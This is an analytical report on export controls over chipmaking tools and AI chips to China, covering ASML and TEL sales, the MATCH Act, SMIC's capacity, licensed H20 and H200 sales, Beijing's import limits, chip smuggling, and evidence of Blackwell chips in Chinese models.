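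Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls on advanced machines in 2023. The Dutch rules, which took effect late that year, covered ASML's three newest immersion models. ASML needed an American licence to ship an older model, the NXT:1980i, to certain advanced Chinese factories, but could still sell it to other Chinese customers. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of this model and its predecessor.

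In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making machines from countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. It also added several Chinese chipmakers to the Entity List, though ASML and TEL could generally keep supplying them under their own governments' rules.

### Who sold what to China

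Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022. China's share of the companies' combined revenue rose from about 25% to 39%, partly because their sales outside China fell from roughly $69 billion to $60 billion, based on the committee's figures. China accounted for 44% of TEL's revenue in 2024 and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

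Chinese chipmakers had time to stock up between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and they kept buying afterwards. The table shows how many of ASML's lithography machines went to China.

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (without water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

When Dutch controls cut orders for two of the newest models to zero, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Buyers said these machines were for less advanced factories, but the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are thought to be running in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT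 and YMTC have enough machines in stock for three years of expansion.

Sales to companies on American restricted lists give some idea of whether American firms lost business to foreign rivals. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were on a list at the time fell by 56%, from about $1.8 billion in 2022 to $786 million in 2024. ASML's and TEL's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. The House Select Committee concludes that American rules gave foreign companies an unfair advantage.

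The comparison overstates how much business moved from American to foreign suppliers. The United States listed more Chinese companies during this period, including YMTC in December 2022, so a foreign supplier's sales to listed companies could rise even if it sold each customer the same amount as before. ASML also made most of the foreign sales, and none of the three American companies makes lithography machines, so Dutch lithography is a weaker example of backfill than Crosignani and colleagues suggest. TEL competes with the American firms and probably took some of their orders, but its $1.23 billion includes any sales it would have made anyway.

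American companies also found other customers in China. Lam sold about $900 million less to listed companies in 2024 than in 2023, while its sales to companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The House Select Committee suspects that the newer customers were taking the place of the listed ones. By the committee's figures, Lam's total sales to China rose from about $4.4 billion to $6.3 billion. Chinese toolmakers must also have taken some of the sales that American companies lost. Their share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, but the data do not show how much each foreign supplier lost to them.

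The United States put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020 but still licensed many sales to it. It refused applications by default only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Most of the approved exports were probably for making older kinds of chips, but they still helped SMIC expand.

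ASML's dependence on China has since declined. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. (The 33% that some reports give for 2025 probably excludes servicing.) Other customers are evidently buying more, since bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that ASML still plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, as many as the year before, and to raise capacity by 30% in 2027. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had predicted that excluding China would cause at most a temporary hiccup, because somebody would build the factories elsewhere.

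### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Chip-making machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a supplier keeps some influence after the sale. The United States has barred American engineers from servicing China's advanced chip factories since 2022. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that in 2025 American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict servicing by TEL and ASML as well. But ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the two companies could still service machines in factories known to make advanced chips, and that the United States had not substantially updated its chip controls since December 2024.

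Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to all of China. It would also deny sales, parts and servicing by default to five companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable rules, which could be extended by 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on the allies' companies directly.

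The original bill also banned a type of etching machine across China, but an amendment removed that ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The remaining countrywide ban would affect ASML and Nikon but no big American toolmaker. Lisa Martin found that allies follow a leader who visibly bears costs, which suggests that this imbalance makes it harder to win European support for the bill. The bill's sponsors can reply that American companies already accept a servicing ban that ASML and TEL do not.

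A servicing ban could work faster than a ban on new machines, because Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled machines but still need ASML's engineers to maintain them. IO+ reports that without maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill expect Chinese companies to respond by taking the machines apart and copying them. That seems a real risk, since relying on ASML's help gives factories a good reason to leave their machines intact, and the ban would remove it. But taking a machine apart would not teach a company how to make the Zeiss lenses inside, as the Bucy task force would have pointed out.

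ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. That servicing reportedly brings in only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, about 3–4% of ASML's revenue, so his estimate must include lost sales to customers who would stop buying machines that ASML could not maintain.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable in November, and its foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that he was trying to stop the bill from passing. At a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November, EU trade chief Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France said the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. By then, the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to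 the annual defence bill.

China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be caught between two countries' laws, as Dresser France was in 1982. This time one of the two countries would be the buyer, China, where ASML has staff and a repair centre.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7 nm processors for other firms, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). It used its newest process to make the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones. Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada* puts the process in the 5 nm class, but Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown that found 7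 nm-class technology. SMIC had packed more transistors into the same space, but the chip used power much less efficiently than foreign ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis likened the performance of the Pro version, launched in late 2025, to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, for 7 nm production. The House Select Committee thinks the yield may be much lower than it would be with better machines. SMIC also reports only its total capacity, most of which is for older kinds of chips. In the second quarter of 2026, that total was equivalent to 1.1 million eight-inch wafers a month, and SMIC used 93.7% of it. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that 7 nm capacity now limits Chinese AI chips more than design does.

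Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make give a rough idea of advanced output. The American government put the figure for 2025 at no more than 200,000. One independent analysis expected 800,000, because of a stockpile that may have involved an export violation. It expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, about 18 to 70 times Huawei's estimated output. Many of those chips were two to four times as powerful as Huawei's best.

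The tool controls probably account for a good part of this gap. SMIC's advanced capacity has grown only slowly since 2020, while Chinese production of older chips, which the controls mostly don't cover, has expanded quickly. But because of the memory shortage, more lithography machines alone would not let Huawei make as many AI chips as it wanted.

SMIC's finances look much better than its technology. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). By the second quarter, SMIC had become the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, with 5.4% of the market. Its managers said that quarter's growth came mostly from AI-related parts other than processors, such as power-management chips. The record sales are therefore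 weak evidence that SMIC has overcome the controls on advanced production.

### How far Chinese machines have replaced imports

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground mainly outside lithography. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing China's first immersion DUV lithography machines and planned to make about five that year and twenty in 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Five machines would be about 4% of ASML's output for the year, and they still need more testing before factories can rely on them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had estimated in June that China would probably not use such machines commercially until the mid-2030s.

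Some critical parts of the new machines still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have limited production. Another Chinese lithography company, SMEE, claims that over 90% of the key components in its chip-printing machines are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even then, a machine may be impossible to build without one foreign part. The allies could therefore also restrict components, though this would work only for parts that Chinese suppliers cannot soon make.

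Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had also built a prototype EUV machine, but The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) describes it as years from production. Hsiao (2026) finds in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese chipmakers can now make money on older chips but still lag in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips.

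### Do controls speed up substitution?

Dassen argues that tighter controls would make China develop competing machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible. A new toolmaker needs factories that will run its machines and report what goes wrong, and a factory that can buy from ASML or Lam has little reason to volunteer. The Soviet gas ministry was similarly reluctant to test domestic turbines until the American embargo left it with few alternatives.

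The House Select Committee replies that China wanted its own machines long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap set a target date of 2025 for immersion DUV machines and 2030 for EUV machines. China's main state chip fund raised $52 billion in its 2014 and 2019 rounds. The committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use, in which case further controls would not speed them up.

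The roadmap and the early funding show convincingly that China would have tried anyway, but not how fast it would have progressed. The evidence that toolmakers could not absorb more money is weak, because the committee relies on a study from March 2021, before the main American controls. Investors have since evidently decided that the industry could use more. The state fund has added a third round of about $48 billion, nearly as much as the first two combined, and a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion.

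China's progress against its own targets, however, suggests that the controls have not pushed its programme far ahead of schedule. If the machines announced in July work, China will have reached its immersion target about a year late. But the original target may have been unrealistic, and without the controls China might have missed it by much more.

Chinese chipmakers ordered large numbers of the NXT:1980i while they could still get it, although Beijing had wanted a domestic alternative for nearly a decade. Some of this was stockpiling against future bans, but it also suggests that they preferred the foreign machine. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers orders they would not otherwise win. The committee partly concedes this when it argues that narrow controls let Chinese companies develop a few restricted machines at a time, with experienced factories as customers. It wants much broader controls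 so that China has to replace everything at once, with fewer working factories in which to test the replacements.

Liu and colleagues' study of Chinese patenting after the 2007 American rule is still the best evidence that controls cause substitution. A similar comparison of chip-making machines that came under control at different dates would help settle the question. For now, the most likely answer is that controls have sped up an existing programme by bringing it customers and probably money, but have not yet helped it enough to replace ASML.

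## AI chips sold to China under licence

China's AI developers still want chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, because SMIC cannot make enough advanced processors for them. The United States has restricted these sales since October 2022. AMD, the main alternative outside China, is also American, so Washington can block sales without first persuading an ally to do the same. Huawei, a Chinese company with government support, is the supplier most likely to get the lost orders.

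### How a performance threshold works

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a TPP of 15,832, because the chip does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

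The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, so Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing power the same and sold the chip to China as the A800. It then turned the much faster H100 into the H800 in the same way. A slower connection can delay the training of large models, which uses thousands of chips at once, but clever software can hide much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

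In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on "performance density", which is a chip's TPP divided by its area (Mondaq, 2023). If a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 16,000 into ten chips of 1,600 each, every one is well below the TPP limit of 4,800, but together they do the same work on the same amount of silicon. Splitting the chip doesn't change its density, so a density limit still covers all ten.

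Nvidia responded with the H20, a large chip with little computing power for its size. Chips with that performance density needed a licence if their total processing performance (TPP) was 2,400 or more, and the H20's was 2,368. The rule did not limit memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 a large amount of it.

The United States faced similar problems in the 1990s, when it set a performance threshold for computers and processors. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, recalls that buyers combined chips that fell below the threshold, and that officials had to keep raising it because ordinary chips kept improving. The density test addresses some of the combining but does not adjust for improvements in ordinary chips.

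### Training a model and using it

The table compares the H20 and H200 with AMD's MI325X, Huawei's Ascend 910C and the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's newest family, Rubin, is one generation after Blackwell.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second |
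| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB a second |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB a second |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB a second |

Memory speed matters more for some jobs and computing power for others. A language model writes its answer one short piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times. With a single user, a model on an H20 therefore writes at 83% of its speed on an H200, although the H20 has only 15% of the computing power. Companies normally serve many users at once, so each reading is shared across more answers and computing power matters more.

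In training, a chip processes thousands of pieces of text each time it reads the model's parameters, so it spends most of its time calculating. Matching the calculating speed of one H200 takes almost seven H20s. The H20 was therefore decent for running models (inference) but poor for training them from scratch. This distinction has blurred because developers now train models to reason by having them write many trial answers, which is inference.

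### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

The government had little time to collect any money, because Chinese regulators told state-backed buyers the same month to avoid the H20, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The United States had taken three months to change its policy on a chip it had previously allowed, and Chinese officials had good reason to think it might do so again.

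A revenue share also changes the incentives of competing suppliers, because the government that issues the licences earns money directly from the sales it is supposed to screen.

### The H200 licence

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. The United States had kept the H100 from China since 2022.

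The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously refused such applications by default, but it would now consider each one on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X's TPP is 1% below the limit. Nvidia had designed chips to fit the rules in 2022 and 2023, but this time BIS set the limits to fit chips already on sale. It also excluded any chip not yet commercially available in the United States, so that nobody could design a new one for the Chinese market.

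The exporter had to certify that its sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It could ship to China at most half as much of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 800,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive 400,000. The cap protects the American lead in that one product, but it does not depend on how much computing power China already has or what the Chinese military could do with more.

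The policy applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips must therefore go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, before they go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route lets the government charge its 25% as an import tariff.

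Chinese buyers had to promise to screen their own customers so that nobody on an American blacklist could use the chips remotely. Bucy's task force would have given that promise little weight. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s despite being on the American export blacklist, according to Reuters reporting in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times).

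According to the same article, Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told members of Congress on 2 December that the Commerce Department had sent Nvidia a draft of the conditions early in the year. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter passed on their views in a call with American agencies. This account comes from a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which has been critical of the sales, and it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. Regulators often consult an industry about the details of a rule, but it is unusual to consult the customers the rule is meant to restrain.

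### What BIS approved

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the applications to sell AI chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026.

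Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reports that Tencent was to receive 150,000 of these chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the car maker BYD 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

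The approvals are weak evidence of what China received. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the documents mark the orders as "not shipped". By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

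### Beijing's limits on buying

By then the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of the chip for training models, but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. The total might be under 200,000 chips.

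The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing issued case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Other customers had been able to buy the H200 since 2024, about two years before Chinese buyers received it.

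In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this total covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, which include both the H20 and the H200. If all the chips were H200s at around $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000. That fits quite well with the reports of 10,000 chips for each of several companies.

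The revenue doesn't fit a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Nvidia may not have counted the chips as sold, dealers may have bought some of them elsewhere, or the two sources may have been wrong. The stockpile figure is much less certain than the revenue figure.

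Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it might start again. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia withdrew them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The day before Kress spoke, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and Congress was pressing Nvidia about smuggling. Any of these could have made the sales not worth continuing.

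Nvidia could easily afford to give up its licensed sales to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, and the licensed sales were less than 2% of that. Nvidia has not left China altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

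### Three positions

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued for years that the United States should sell AI chips to China. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In early December he still argued that a complete ban could speed up the development of Chinese processors, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Kessler made a similar case when the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy, saying in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

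The strongest argument for allowing these sales concerns software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and adapting them to Huawei's chips takes months. A Chinese company that can buy H200s has little reason to do that work, and Huawei will find it hard to improve its software without customers who do. Meanwhile, American companies keep their lead because their chips are two generations newer. The argument gets some support from Chinese chipmakers' preference for ASML's machines over domestic ones.

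Nvidia, AMD and the US government all earn money from the sales. Nvidia's accounts show that its direct financial interest in H200 sales to China is small, but it had also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there, which could have been a much larger business.

McGuire, Mast and other critics in both parties would rather deny China the chips. They argue that China's AI industry lacks computing power more than anything else. If factories and memory limit Huawei's output, Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's total computing power without taking an order from Huawei. American AI developers gain most from denial, since they compete with Chinese developers for customers and with everybody for chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among the strongest advocates of denial.

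Lewis is pessimistic about denial for a different reason. He thinks chip controls will probably leave China with a stronger AI and chip industry, as he believes earlier controls did with satellites, drones and processors. If he is right, Huawei has the most to gain. He also notes that the United States has hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips, without success. His argument assumes only that a refusal raises Chinese investment by more than China loses in the meantime, not that sales would keep China dependent, as Huang claims.

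### Huawei's output and the shortage of chips

These positions differ most sharply on whether American chips replace Huawei chips or add to them. The evidence suggests that in 2026 they add to them. The table uses the earlier estimate of 300,000 Huawei chips for 2026 and converts the other quantities into Ascend 910C equivalents by TPP alone, ignoring differences in memory and software.

| Quantity | Chips | Equivalent in Huawei 910Cs |
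|---|---|---|
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $30,000 each | 80,000 | 106,000 |
| Reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 264,000 |
| American approvals to May 2026 | 879,000 | at least 1.16 million |

If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything that BIS approved, they would have supplied China with nearly four times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. Deliveries up to Beijing's much lower limit would still have nearly matched Huawei's output. These imports would be smaller relative to the whole Chinese supply, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips. The comparison also depends heavily on the estimate of Huawei's output, which is very uncertain.

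Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much for a chip from 2024 if they could get enough Huawei chips that did the same job. However, these are asking prices in an unofficial market, and they come from one unnamed source.

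China also has less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted was in the United States and 15% in China. Its survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and secretive Chinese owners may have been harder to count. The estimate also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

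The biggest problem for Huang's argument is that Beijing restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy. Selling to China can slow Huawei down only if those companies are free to choose Nvidia. The government has reserved inference for Chinese chips as far as it can, since inference depends most on memory bandwidth and Huawei's weakness in computing power matters less there. It allows H200s mainly for training, where Chinese companies find them hardest to replace. Before the first deliveries, officials were also considering whether to make each company that imported H200s buy Chinese chips as well. By controlling the quantity of imports in this way, Beijing can fill gaps in Chinese supply with American chips and still preserve Huawei's customer base.

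The same behaviour weakens the claim that American export restrictions are what build up Huawei. Beijing turned away the H20 in 2025 and most of the H200s in 2026, when Washington was willing to sell, so Huawei would have had a protected market whether or not the United States allowed sales. The original ban in 2022 may well have persuaded Beijing to protect that market, and renewed sales could not easily undo that. If so, the United States has already suffered much of the harm Lewis warns about, and selling H200s now would not reverse it.

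Huang and Lewis may have a better case over a longer period. If Chinese factories solve their memory and lithography problems, Huawei could increase its output quickly, and orders from companies that had wanted Nvidia chips would pay for the expansion. How soon this might happen depends mainly on the tools and parts those factories can get.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading American models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. This is quite good evidence that the ban is working, since companies do not usually volunteer that their product is worse than a competitor's. DeepSeek would also like Washington to lift the ban, but saying that the ban works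 seems unlikely to persuade American officials to lift it.

Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Zhang Yuchun of SuperCloud, a Chinese cloud company, told Reuters in late 2025 that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

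Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power might suggest. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that they had been about seven months behind the best American models on average since 2023. Defenders of chip sales can fairly ask what the controls have achieved if China stays this close with perhaps a fifth of America's computing power.

One answer is that banned chips still reach Chinese developers. Researchers recently found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the seven-month gap partly reflects American hardware and might be wider if the controls worked properly. Chinese developers can also learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models, neither of which needs many chips.

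Comparing only the best models also leaves out much of what companies use computing power for. A company can concentrate its chips on training one good model and then have too few left to serve millions of users or to try out many ideas for the next one. Liang's and Tencent's complaints suggest that Chinese companies are in roughly this position. The shortage probably limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run more than it limits the quality of their best model.

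Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That would repeat the H200 policy with a chip more than twice as powerful. The sales might hurt Huawei or only help Chinese developers, again depending on how many chips Huawei could make by then and how many American chips Beijing let in.

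## AI chips through third countries: smuggling and rented computing

Chinese AI developers can use third countries to get round both governments' limits on chip sales. Some obtain chips smuggled into China in violation of American law. Others rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet, a practice most of the industry treated as legal until November 2026.

Rented computing also leaves the supplier with more control than smuggling does. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the same day, but nobody can take back a smuggled chip once it is running in China, just as nobody could take back Toshiba's machines in Leningrad.

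### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, largely press reports about particular deals.

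Court cases give firmer numbers but cover only the smugglers who were caught. In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, they used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips, or about 4% of the think tank's middle estimate for 2024. About 25 operations of that size could account for the whole estimate, but the case doesn't show how many existed.

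The most prominent alleged buyer is DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report that smugglers had Blackwell chips installed and inspected in data centres abroad, then removed and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such data centres, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). Both allegations rely on unnamed sources.

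American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. It has bought billions of dollars' worth of them and built data centres across south-east Asia. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Singapore and the United States are investigating. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for his department's decision not to put the company on the Entity List.

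Singaporean and American investigators do not seem to be working well together. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI gave little help despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Super Micro (The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Norway had a similar experience when it asked other CoCom members for help with the Kongsberg case.

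### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published his evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He needed only the models' parameters, which the Chinese companies had released.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their arrangement in the model depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Among Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched, so DePue looked for a seed and a number of cores that would reproduce those few.

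He searched about 6 trillion combinations, so the best match by luck alone should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. For six models, the strongest match to a Blackwell chip was 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above ordinary variation. These models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, whose earlier models had matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

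DePue then tested some of the matches on real chips. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them. In mid-November his public files covered only some of the models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

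The study is strong evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting numbers, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It is weaker evidence that Blackwells were used for training, because a developer can start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. But a company with only a few Blackwells would have little reason to start a large model on them.

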